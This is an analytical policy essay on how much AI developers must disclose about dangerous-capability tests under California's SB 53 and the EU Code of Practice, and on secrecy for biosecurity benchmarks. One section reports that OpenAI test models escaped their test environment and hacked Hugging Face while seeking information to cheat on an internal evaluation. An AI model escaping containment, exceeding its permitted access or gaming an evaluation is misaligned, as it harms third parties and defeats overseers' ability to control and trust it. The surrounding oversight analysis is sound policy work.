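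The coalition also worried that a published protocol could tie a developer to a safeguard after it had found a better one. The July text already addressed much of this by letting a developer change its protocol if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though this would still have meant some extra paperwork whenever the science changed.

Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. It argued that detailed reports would erode a developer's competitive edge and disclose weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It also mentioned the "legal and reputational risks" of publishing, which are a poor reason for secrecy. In its letter, the group objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the bill's July 8 text didn't contain.

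In September, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked legislators for reducing the level of detail the bill required, but still wanted more protection for trade secrets and sensitive information. They now objected to the confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, arguing that criminals or foreign governments might steal them.

The trade groups predicted that publishing model reports would help attackers or competitors, but they gave no example of a report that had done so and no evidence of how often it happens, although leading developers were already publishing such reports voluntarily. Such harm might be hard to trace, and companies had presumably left out whatever they considered most sensitive.

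### Did the bill require a roadmap?

The Alliance's letter does not mention the redaction clause, which was already in the July 8 text, more than six weeks before the letter. The clause let developers remove whatever was necessary to protect their cybersecurity or public safety, which seems to cover any passage that would guide an attacker.

Suppose a developer's tests showed that its content filter missed harmful requests in one language. The July text required the developer to publish its safeguard test results, but the developer could have removed the name of the language and written that it had withheld an unfixed weakness to protect public safety. An attacker would learn that the filter had a weakness, which most attackers would assume anyway.

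Chamber of Progress did address the clause, arguing that describing the "character and justification" of a redaction could itself reveal a vulnerability or a business strategy. This can happen, particularly when a report contains only one redaction, but the bill required the description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If naming the language's family would have revealed too much, the developer could have described the weakness more vaguely.

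A better objection is that the bill asked for specific detail and also allowed developers to remove it, so a cautious company might not have known how much it could withhold without risking a penalty. But under the July amendments, an honest mistake about a redaction would have cost a large developer almost nothing. The maximum penalty for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger was $10,000, and a company could avoid paying for a first violation by correcting it within 30 days.

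Redaction also depends on staff recognizing dangerous material, and they may miss details that are harmless separately but useful together. A less detailed report reduces that risk. None of the letters presents evidence on whether published details of safeguards help attackers much in practice.

By September, the coalition's main complaint about redactions was that developers had to justify them. It preferred a rule that wouldn't require developers to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or "other confidential or proprietary information" at all. If a developer removed its account of how it elicited a model's abilities, the redaction clause would require it to leave a visible gap and give some explanation. The coalition's rule would let it omit the account without anyone knowing that it existed.

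The phrase "confidential or proprietary" is also much broader than "trade secret". Almost everything in an assessment, including an embarrassing score, is confidential until the company publishes it, so this exemption could have let developers withhold nearly anything. The September text didn't adopt it.

The Alliance made a stronger, though overstated, complaint that the bill gave no protection to the auditor's summary, which was to go to the attorney general. The redaction clause applied only to documents that the developer itself published. But the July amendments exempted these summaries from California's public records law and forbade the attorney general to include trade secrets in the yearly public report. The attorney general could still pass the summaries on to legislators and other agencies.

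The amendments didn't require the auditor to keep information confidential, but the developer would have hired the auditor and could have put that duty in the contract. If legislators thought a contract too weak, they could have written the duty into the law. Concern about leaks is a good reason to control what auditors do with trade secrets, but a much weaker reason to have no auditors.

### The case for disclosure

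Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In July the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the requirements were minimal compared with what leading developers already did voluntarily. They stressed that the bill only required companies to be open about their approach and didn't prescribe any technical standard.

The sponsors' argument partly answers the security argument, because if several developers publish assessments by choice, they must find some level of publication tolerable. But a voluntary report includes only what a company is willing to reveal, and the July text called for things that companies often leave out, such as how far outsiders could reproduce the results. The sponsors' argument therefore supports the September text better than the stronger July one.

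They also quoted the California Report's warning that readers may treat pre-release assessments of a model as assurances that it is safe. That is a good reason to publish the evidence along with the conclusion, because readers who see only the conclusion may be reassured by a test that was too weak to find anything.

The California Report's main historical precedent was the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The report concluded from this that policymakers and outside researchers need access to companies' own risk assessments, because the companies know the most about their products. Without those assessments, legislators can't ask good questions about a danger that only the companies have measured.

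The tobacco precedent supports publishing scores and conclusions. It is less helpful on elicitation methods and safeguard details, because describing a gap in a content filter might help someone misuse a model, a risk that didn't arise with studies linking cigarettes to cancer. A tobacco company that kept its findings secret was protecting itself from customers, courts and regulators. An AI company may have that motive too, but it can also have a real security reason for secrecy.

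The experts recognized this difference, writing that developers could publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models had already demonstrated those risks. Specific details of a vulnerability needed more care, and people who could fix the problem should hear about it before the public.

CalChamber's coalition quoted that passage in both July and September. The passage supports withholding details of concrete weaknesses while they are being fixed, but the coalition wanted permission to omit them altogether. In September the coalition also used the passage to argue against the confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. That argument was weak, because a summary need not describe any specific vulnerability and the bill restricted access to staff with a specific need to know. The worry that hackers could steal the summaries is reasonable,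 but it applies to every sensitive file a government holds.

The experts' second precedent came from energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted lasting harm from their products. The California Report suggests that independent assessment could have helped governments act earlier. It also argues that AI developers can't fully understand their models' risks alone, and that outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are independent of the company.

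Committee staff relied on this argument when they added audits, writing that teachers don't let students grade their own exams. However, the experts were mostly describing people who examine the models themselves. The proposed auditor would have checked whether a company kept its promises, which is useful but narrower. A developer that promised only a weak biology test and carried it out faithfully could have passed the audit.

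Anthropic endorsed the bill, and its letter describes the narrower September requirements, including summaries and confidential reports on internal use. Anthropic wrote that these requirements would formalize what it and other developers already did. It argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that published its assessments while its competitors did not might lose business as a result, but a law that bound all of them would remove much of that disadvantage.

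Anthropic's endorsement is evidence that at least one leading developer thought it could publish summaries without seriously harming its business. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since a rule close to its existing practice would cost it little and might cost its competitors more. Its letter also doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted the audits or the level of detail in the July version.

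Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes the law from the other side for lacking verification. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand unredacted records, and the July amendments to SB 53 would have given an auditor access to them, but the September text leaves the unredacted material with the developer. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban gives developers a reason to be careful, but it is hard to enforce against a misleading omission that nobody else can see.

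### Which cuts protected secrets?

Staff didn't say which objection each cut was meant to address, so the trade groups' letters are the best available guide. The change to assessments of internal use is the clearest concession to secrecy. A company may use a powerful model for months before competitors know it exists, and a public assessment could reveal the model and some of its abilities. Sending a summary to a state agency protects that information while still letting the government learn something about the risk.

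Committee staff wrote that the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model, so the assessments withheld from the public may cover the period when a warning would be most valuable. But this compromise is better than most of the others, because the government still receives the assessments.

The change from specific detail to general descriptions also addressed a concern about secrecy, since CalChamber's coalition had argued that the required detail would help attackers. But the same change addressed the coalition's worry about being tied to one safeguard, which was about flexibility and liability. Secrecy was likewise only one reason for the shorter reports on new models. Chamber of Progress attacked the longer reports as a danger to security and competition, but the coalition's July letter asked for high-level summaries so that developers could rely on their existing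 model reports, and it listed confidentiality as a separate request.

Legislators dropped the audits after objections about both secrecy and practicality. The Alliance's complaint that the market was immature had some merit, and people who commented on a draft of the California Report had raised it too. But legislators had already postponed the audits to 2030 for that reason. They could have kept that date and added trade secret protections.

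Other cuts mainly reduced costs or the number of companies affected. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and required a much shorter report from smaller frontier developers. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. These changes may be sensible, but they don't make any particular piece of information safer.

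Several changes reduced liability. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and a false statement no longer broke the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident and dropped the duty to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed a threshold. That duty wouldn't have required a developer to reveal its test questions or scaffold.

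The bill also lost its whistleblower protection for contractors. CalChamber's coalition had argued that covering them would confuse employment law, and that whistleblowers might abuse the protections in ways that compromised companies' trade secrets and damaged their reputations. Staff pointed out that the change left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) unprotected. Some of them see material the public can't, so their ability to report a serious problem matters more when a company publishes less.

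Some of the information that legislators removed has no obvious reason to be secret. Competitors can't copy a product by learning that an outside evaluator had three days with it, and attackers gain nothing from learning that the evaluator had to stay silent about the results. A developer's reasons for releasing a model and the limitations of its tests usually wouldn't help competitors or attackers either, although a few details might need redaction. Disclosing these facts can embarrass a company or help someone sue it, but it also helps readers decide how much to trust a reassuring score.

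### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. That August, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to avoid any AI regulation that could drive startups out of California, according to 김 (2026), *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*. A year later the company asked California to strengthen the law.

The request followed an incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI revealed the breach voluntarily, since California's disclosure rules did not cover it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after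 the hack*.

The September 2025 cuts help explain the gap. In the July draft, loss of control over a model counted as a critical safety incident if it caused death, injury or property damage. The September text removed property damage from that list. It isn't clear that the Hugging Face breach would have met the July definition either, but the developer would at least have had to consider whether it did.

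The dropped duty to report when a model reaches a threshold might also have mattered. Less than a month after OpenAI learned of the breach, it said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The July amendments would probably have required OpenAI to tell the attorney general. OpenAI chose to announce the result, but another developer might not.

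OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that such measures are expensive, and that the technology executive Darren Kimura doubts OpenAI's competitors could all afford them.

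These proposals barely address the disclosure of dangerous capability assessments. They wouldn't restore the detailed results, the statement on reproducibility or the information about outside evaluators. According to 김, OpenAI also wants developers to share ways of detecting problems early and responding quickly. That could spread useful methods within the industry, but the public might not see any of them.

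OpenAI has moved further on audits by endorsing Illinois's approach, which adds mandatory third-party audits to the kind of reporting that California and New York require, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, was pleasantly surprised. In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state laws until Congress acts.

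On the same day, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing that OpenAI supported. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills, partly because national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports.

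The new laws cover audits that companies need in order to comply with state law, and SB 53 still doesn't require one. But the register should weaken the complaint that companies have no established way to find a reputable auditor. If legislators revive the 2030 audits, they will have to decide how auditors must protect trade secrets and whether the public will learn the auditors' conclusions.

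## What did industry and its critics argue over the EU Code of Practice?

California's legislators dropped the auditor who would have read what developers keep from the public, but the EU gave that job to a regulator. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives a long, almost unredacted report on each new model. The first draft, of November 2024, would have had companies publish the whole report with redactions. The final text, of July 10, 2025, has them publish only a summary, and lets them publish nothing about some models.

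The drafters narrowed the duty to publish only partly because of secrecy. In explaining the change, they wrote that developers found the duty burdensome and that it went further than the AI Act.

The drafters were independent experts whom the AI Office chose to chair the working groups. They received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops for developers, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). In the second and third drafts, they added notes on the feedback behind their changes, usually attributing objections to "providers", the AI Act's word for developers, or just to "stakeholders". The notes are therefore a fair guide to what the industry wanted, though they seldom identify which company wanted it.

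### From the whole report to a summary

The first draft called the document a Safety and Security Report. A developer had to send it to the AI Office before the decision it supported, in particular before putting a model on the market, and it had to be the same report that the company itself used to decide. It needed enough scientific detail for someone else to assess the methods. The developer then had to publish it, but could redact anything that would "substantially increase systemic risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". (Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.)

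Under the wording on commercial information, a company couldn't remove a passage just because it was sensitive. It had to judge whether the commercial harm from publishing it would be out of proportion to what readers would gain. For example, a description of a scaffold might help competitors a little, but also show readers that the testers had made a serious effort. SB 53's exemption for trade secrets doesn't require this comparison.

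In open questions attached to this part of the draft, the drafters asked which kinds of transparency increase systemic risk, when most kinds presumably help others reduce it. They also asked how burdensome publication could be, given that companies already published model cards and system cards.

According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers called publishing the reports overly burdensome and said it went beyond the AI Act. The drafters responded by letting companies publish "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" instead. They also presented the permission to redact sensitive commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already granted it in the same words.

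The main concession was letting companies publish a substitute document, such as a system card, instead of a redacted copy of the regulator's report. To redact the report, a company has to decide line by line what to take out, but when it writes a separate system card, it can leave things out without readers seeing any gaps.

The second draft also suggested that companies publish some information about a model within five days of its release in the EU, and a new version of their framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. These deadlines were "performance indicators", which the drafters later said they had never meant to be compulsory. The third draft dropped all such indicators, and no later version set a deadline for publication.

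The AI Office also lost time to review reports before launch. Developers worried that sending a report before launch would look like asking for permission, so the drafters moved the deadline to the day the model goes on the market. They only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks before that, and the third draft dropped the encouragement.

The third draft, in March 2025, made the duty to publish conditional. Companies had to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The drafters acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry, but wrote that the change brought the Code closer to the AI Act. They seem to have reasoned that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't separately require them to publish their assessments,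 so the Code could ask for publication only as a way of assessing or mitigating a risk.

That is a respectable legal argument, but it has nothing to do with whether any particular fact is dangerous or valuable. A legislature that wanted more disclosure could answer it by changing the law.

The third draft was still fairly demanding where it did apply. It listed public awareness, societal resilience and risk detection as possible benefits of publication. A company could publish a summary instead of the full report, but the summary had to cover the testing methods, with details showing they were rigorous, as well as the results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model.

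Most of this is not in the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The condition remains, now worded as "if and insofar as necessary". The public summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the measure on publication no longer mentions methods or reasons for release.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
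|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI Office gets the report | Before the decision it supports | By launch, preferably two weeks before | By launch | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| What the company publishes | The report | The report, or a model or system card | The report or a summary, where necessary | A summary, where necessary |
| Public account of methods | As in the report | Not specified for a card | Required in a summary | Not specified |
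| Sensitive commercial information | Removable if the harm outweighs the benefit to society | Same | Same | Removable |
| Models exempt by name | None | None | None | Those "similarly safe or safer" |

### What the final wording changed

The final measure allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information" but omits the words about societal benefit. A company that regards its number of testing hours as commercially sensitive can therefore leave it out without having to argue that the harm to its business outweighs the benefit to the public.

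The measure can arguably be read more strictly. Samwald and colleagues write that all of it should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If outsiders needed a fact to assess a risk, a company that withheld it for commercial reasons would be working against that aim. But the measure doesn't settle what happens when a fact is both necessary and commercially sensitive, and the glossary defines "appropriate" but not "necessary", so in practice the company makes the first decision.

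The publication exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is new in the final text. The third draft had used a similar comparison only to excuse developers from outside testing. Under that draft, a model qualified if it raised no new risk scenarios, scored no higher than the earlier model on the relevant tests, and had no extra abilities. If a company sells a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already reported on, and the new version is worse at everything dangerous, the public would learn little from a second report.

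The company explains why the model qualifies for the exemption only in its report to the AI Office, and the Code doesn't require it to announce publicly that it has relied on the exemption. Someone who finds no summary on the company's website can't tell whether the model is a harmless variant, the company thought publication unnecessary for some other reason, or the summary is late. Publishing a single sentence naming the earlier model would fix this and would be unlikely to help an attacker or competitor.

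The final measure also has no general exemption for dangerous information. Earlier drafts allowed a company to remove anything that would substantially increase systemic risk, which would have covered the name of a pathogen in a sample question. The final wording covers only commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards or security. This gap probably doesn't matter much, because a high-level summary doesn't need to name the pathogen, and nobody could sensibly claim that publishing the name was necessary to reduce a risk.

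The Code's second draft limited what public documents could reveal about how a company guards its model weights, so that publication wouldn't undermine those protections. The third draft kept that limit, but required companies to give "the greatest level of detail possible given the state of science" within it. The final text asks only for high-level descriptions. The limit was sensible in all three versions, but the final text is worse for dropping the requirement to disclose as much as the limit allows.

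### What developers asked for

The best evidence of the industry's reasoning about trade secrets is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues the developers' side in detail. It didn't contest the measure on publishing assessments, but there was less to object to by then because the drafters had made that duty conditional.

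The paper's complaint about trade secrets was about information that developers would give the regulator. The Code has a separate documentation form for all general-purpose models, including ones that pose no special danger. The form included questions about how a model's architecture departed from standard designs, how many data points the developer used, and how it produced synthetic training data. The paper argued that the answers could expose trade secrets without clearly helping regulators. It proposed that developers give ranges for the data and describe how the architecture affects the model's behavior instead of describing the architecture itself.

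The second proposal is good for safety, since a regulator worried about a model's behavior may learn more from a description of the effects than from a diagram. But the AI Office would have received the form only on request, and under a duty to keep it confidential. This paper shows that developers don't always consider such a duty enough. Their objection is stronger for items that also go to companies building products on the model, because some of those companies may be competitors.

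The paper also objected to an early assessment required by the third draft. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about a model, a company would have had to forecast the model's capabilities and describe its plans for testing and safeguards, in many cases before it finished training. The paper called the likely result "premature, incomplete, and misleading", and suggested moving the useful parts into other documents, including the final report on the model.

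The final text roughly did this, replacing the early assessment of each model with a short forward look in the report. The paper's objection about accuracy was reasonable, because forecasts made midway through training can be badly wrong. But the change means the Office learns less about a model while the company is still building it, when a warning would leave the most time to act.

Developers got less of what they wanted on outside testing. The paper argued that it should be optional because few people have the expertise and the standards are immature, much as the Business Software Alliance argued against audits in California. Under the final text, a developer that doesn't use an independent evaluator has to justify this in its report to the AI Office.

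Some developers had also worried about evaluators who wouldn't agree to protect trade secrets. In the third draft, the drafters confirmed that a company could refuse to work with such an evaluator, even if that left it without one. It is reasonable to expect evaluators to keep scaffolds and test questions confidential, but less reasonable to expect them not to disclose that they had only three days for testing. The drafters didn't distinguish between these two kinds of information.

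Contracts can even limit what the regulator reads. The company must include its outside evaluators' reports in the file for the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This exception may partly protect the evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings. The company must still hand over all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, but a restrictive contract could keep an evaluator's doubts about the testing out of the file, because those doubts aren't test results.

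### What critics said

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that took part in three of the four working groups, wrote that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected that developers only had to disclose their "contact details".

That phrase fits the documentation form. Companies had to publish an address where the AI Office and business customers could request the information, and the drafters only encouraged them to publish more. It doesn't fit the safety part of the same draft, which still provided for publishing methods, results and reasons for release where necessary. So the criticism was too sweeping for dangerous capability assessments in March, but it became more accurate when the drafters cut the public account of methods and reasons from the final text.

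No version of the publication measure was stronger than the one before it. People who wanted closer oversight gained more from changes to the confidential report. The third draft's list of contents for that report didn't include samples of a model's answers, but the final text requires some randomly chosen samples and lets the Office ask for many more. The period for keeping documents rose from 12 months after a model's retirement to at least ten years after its launch. The drafters seem to have shifted scrutiny from the public to the regulator and increased it.

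Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine rather than separately certifying each type of car that contains it. Marcus wasn't discussing publication, but the comparison suggests why a specialist regulator might be better placed than the public to read an assessment. Few drivers would understand an engine test report, but they expect someone to have checked the engine and to tell them if it failed. The Code has no equivalent of that announcement.

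### What the regulator gets in exchange

The AI Office's copy contains material that no company would publish. Besides the test results and methods, it includes a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It describes the limitations of every safeguard and how the company protects its model weights. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out.

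Some of this information would interest competitors even more than attackers. The company describes in general terms the techniques it expects to use over the next six months and how its coming models may differ in ability. If it has found a new way to make models more capable, or a much more efficient architecture, and this changes the risks, the Office has to be able to understand that too. Small companies may give less detail. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to keep all of this information confidential.

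This is a far better deal for a regulator than California's, where the unredacted version of a public report stays with the developer.

Suppose a model does badly on a test of cyberattacks because its connection to the tools kept failing. The company might accurately state in a public summary that the model stayed below the company's threshold. An official who reads five randomly chosen transcripts may notice the failed connections within minutes. The company couldn't publish those transcripts if they contained working attacks, so without a confidential reader the mistake might go unnoticed. Random selection also makes it harder for the company to show only its most favorable examples.

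Confidentiality may also make the report franker, because engineers can write that a filter works poorly in one language without worrying that an attacker will read it. There are also hardly any redactions for the company and the Office to argue over.

These are strong arguments for a confidential report but much weaker ones for leaving details out of the public version. Hospitals, laboratories and software companies that might prepare for a new risk can't learn about it from a confidential file in Brussels. Outside researchers can't point out a flaw in a method they have never seen. If officials find the failed connections and persuade the company to repeat the test, the public may never learn that the first result was wrong.

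The arrangement also depends heavily on one institution, the AI Office, which needs staff who can recognize a weak test, time to read long reports from several companies, and the willingness to challenge them. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't oblige the Office to publish its conclusions. An outsider who trusts a summary because a regulator has seen the full version is assuming that somebody read it carefully and would have objected to any problems.

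Theft is another worry. In California, trade groups feared that hackers would steal the state's confidential summaries, and the EU's files are much more detailed. Article 78 requires authorities to secure the information they receive, and the Code provides for secure channels. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A company could reasonably argue for showing officials the most dangerous transcripts on its own premises, though this would make them harder to study.

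The AI Office already receives the scaffold and the transcripts, so the public summary can omit them with little loss. But it doesn't need to omit the number of attempts, the comparison with human experts or the reasons for release. Under the third draft's terms, companies would have published the reasons and a good account of the methods, and the Office would still have received its unredacted report.

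### Signatories and enforcement

Because companies can refuse to sign the Code, their objections carried more weight than they would have against a statute. A stricter text that nobody signed would have achieved little, although the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. An introduction to the safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* mentions difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but still calls the result the best framework of its kind.

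By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Most of the leading Western developers accepted the final text, which suggests that they would tolerate sending a regulator their elicitation methods and an outline of their plans. Their acceptance is much weaker evidence of what they would agree to publish, because the Code calls for so little public disclosure.

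For the same reason, a signatory's published reports are weak evidence that the Code is working. An ordinary system card with a high-level account of the results and safeguards would probably satisfy the final measure, and the drafters said that publishing such accounts was common practice before the Code existed. California now requires something similar. Stronger evidence would be a company publishing, since 2025, a kind of information that it used to leave out and that no other law required.

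The AI Office's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin in August 2026. These powers give companies a stronger reason to take the confidential report seriously, because officials can compare it with the underlying records. If the Office finds an assessment inadequate, it might ask for more samples, or press the company to correct its report or improve a safeguard. The Code doesn't require the company to publish any of those exchanges. It provides for updates to the public summary, but only if they are necessary, the same condition that applies to the original summary. Enforcement could therefore improve the testing considerably while barely changing the public summaries.

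## Should test questions and threat scenarios be secret?

Neither California's law nor the EU Code requires developers to publish any test questions. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a developer withholds, because "test content" can mean the topic of a test, a sample question, the full set of questions and answers, or the detailed threat scenario behind them. A developer can nearly always publish the topic and a sample question, but has much stronger reasons to keep the full set and the detailed scenario secret.

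### The topic and the threat scenario

Without the topic, a score means nothing. Publishing it rarely helps an attacker, who will hardly be surprised that a biological assessment covers virology.

A test's topic can be an attention hazard if it names a narrow, neglected ability. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) describe three tasks for AI agents in *ABC-Bench*. Two cover ordinary laboratory work, and the third tests whether a model can get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They acknowledge the attention hazard but argue that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. This defense is weaker for the third task, because they also write that no published protocol exists for it.

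Attackers may have learned something from the paper. But DNA manufacturers also learned from it that they need better screening. They can work on that without knowing how any model solved the task, while an attacker would still need the method. AI companies had already named the task in their model reports. Publishing the topic seems right here, although the decision is less clear than for most tests.

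A fully specified threat scenario is much more dangerous. It might name a pathogen, list the steps of an attack in order, and explain where attackers usually fail. Even if every fact in it were public, it would spare an attacker the work of selecting and arranging them. The Frontier Model Forum would share such scenarios only with trusted contacts, and would mostly withhold those for the most severe threats even from them.

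McCaslin and colleagues ask for much less to be made public: the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI ability that would help. They suggest that a biological scenario might specify whether the pathogen is known or new, or whether it is a virus or a bacterium. They note that many companies already publish such descriptions in their safety policies and could reuse them. The two proposals therefore hardly conflict on this point.

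Without the full scenario, readers can't check how much of the attack the tests cover. If an attack has nine difficult steps and the developer tested whether the model could help with only two, low scores on those two are not very reassuring. A general outline solves much of this problem. Liu and colleagues explain which stage each of their three tasks represents and say that the tasks don't cover every stage. A developer could do the same for a secret scenario by publishing how many steps it has and how many were tested.

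### What a redacted question shows

McCaslin and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that developers should publish a redacted example question, but they also want a sample answer. They give full credit only if the developer reports whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance.

In their example question, the pathogen is blacked out, but readers can still see several separate parts, including how to do the work safely and how to check that it succeeded. They can also see the instruction for the model to assume access to a high-containment laboratory.

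This shows that the test is open-ended, not multiple choice. The laboratory is more informative, because it fits a scenario about well-equipped experts but not the small group with $15,000 in another of McCaslin and colleagues' sample passages. If a developer used this question to show that its model gave novices little help, an outsider could object without knowing which pathogen the question involved.

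However, once the procedure is removed, a reader can't tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, or see whether the steps were in a textbook. The note on difficulty compares the question only with the rest of the test, which may be easy as a whole. Human scores on the same question would help readers judge how hard it is.

The developer also chooses the example. It could instead draw one at random, as the EU Code requires for the AI Office's samples, then redact it and say so.

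A developer could also publish a harmless question of the same kind, such as one about a failed yeast culture, with its complete answer. Biologists could then check the answer and the grading, although they would have to trust that the real questions were equally hard. Publishing this alongside one redacted real question would give readers a good idea of the test at very little risk.

### How biology benchmarks handle access

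The most open approach is to publish the questions, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They published it because they thought private tests were holding back research, and in particular because they wanted researchers to be able to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

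The team avoided printing the most dangerous facts by asking about related knowledge, such as what a person would have to understand first. They dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with export controls.

Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from their public test and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. This design is sensible because outsiders can inspect the large public test, while the small private set shows whether that test measures what it should. But the public questions are still only a proxy. Li and colleagues write that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

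SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety restrict access to two of their newer tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The main reason to keep its questions private is therefore to keep the test usable. For the pathogen test, the danger of releasing the questions is also a reason.

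People other than a test's makers can use it even when access is restricted. Reflection AI ran both tests on its own model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did the same with its developers' model, using only the 101 virology questions without images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) even gave private questions to novices. It used code names for the benchmarks, and the researchers who collected the data couldn't see the private answers.

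In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues print the prompts for the two ordinary laboratory tasks but, for safety reasons, omit the one for the screening task. They worded that prompt to conceal its purpose from the models, which may be another reason not to print it.

| Benchmark | Who can see the questions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Anyone, except for the questions its makers removed | To support research, using proxies for hazardous knowledge |
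| LAB-Bench | Anyone, for the released questions | Ordinary laboratory work |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Selected developers and researchers | To keep the test usable |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Selected developers and researchers | Pathogens of concern, and to keep the test usable |
| ABC-Bench | Anyone, for two of the three tasks | One prompt withheld for safety |

Liu and colleagues still publish the results for the secret task. Human experts averaged 0.22 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.78. Three models refused every attempt. These results give a government or a DNA manufacturer most of the information it needs without revealing a method to an attacker.

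The missing prompt makes the human comparison harder to check. Liu and colleagues say their experts worked from an earlier version of the prompts that gave more hints. They also suspect the experts' scores are too low, because the tasks required people to write code when a biologist would normally use a design tool. Readers can compare both versions of the two published tasks and judge how much the difference matters, but for the screening task they have to rely on the description.

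### How well secrecy protects a test

Publishing test questions can undermine a test even when the questions themselves are harmless. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. A few participants found questions from two published benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

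The leak may have affected one of their more surprising results. The best model working alone beat the novices who used AI on most of the benchmarks, but on Humanity's Last Exam the novices led 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the back-and-forth between people and models, but leaked answers could explain part of it, since the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

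Keeping a test private helps less than one might expect, though. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which a score can reflect something other than the ability a test is meant to measure:

- The questions were in the model's training data.
- The training data included the documents that the question writers used.
- The answer became public after somebody wrote the question, but before the model's training ended.
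- The question follows such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Secrecy reliably prevents only the first of the five categories of contamination, so a developer that cites contamination as its reason for secrecy should say what it did about the other four. The second is a particular problem in biology, because question writers often work from published papers that a model was probably trained on. Angulo and colleagues audited model documentation and research papers and found none that addressed all five categories, although their coders often disagreed about which categories applied.

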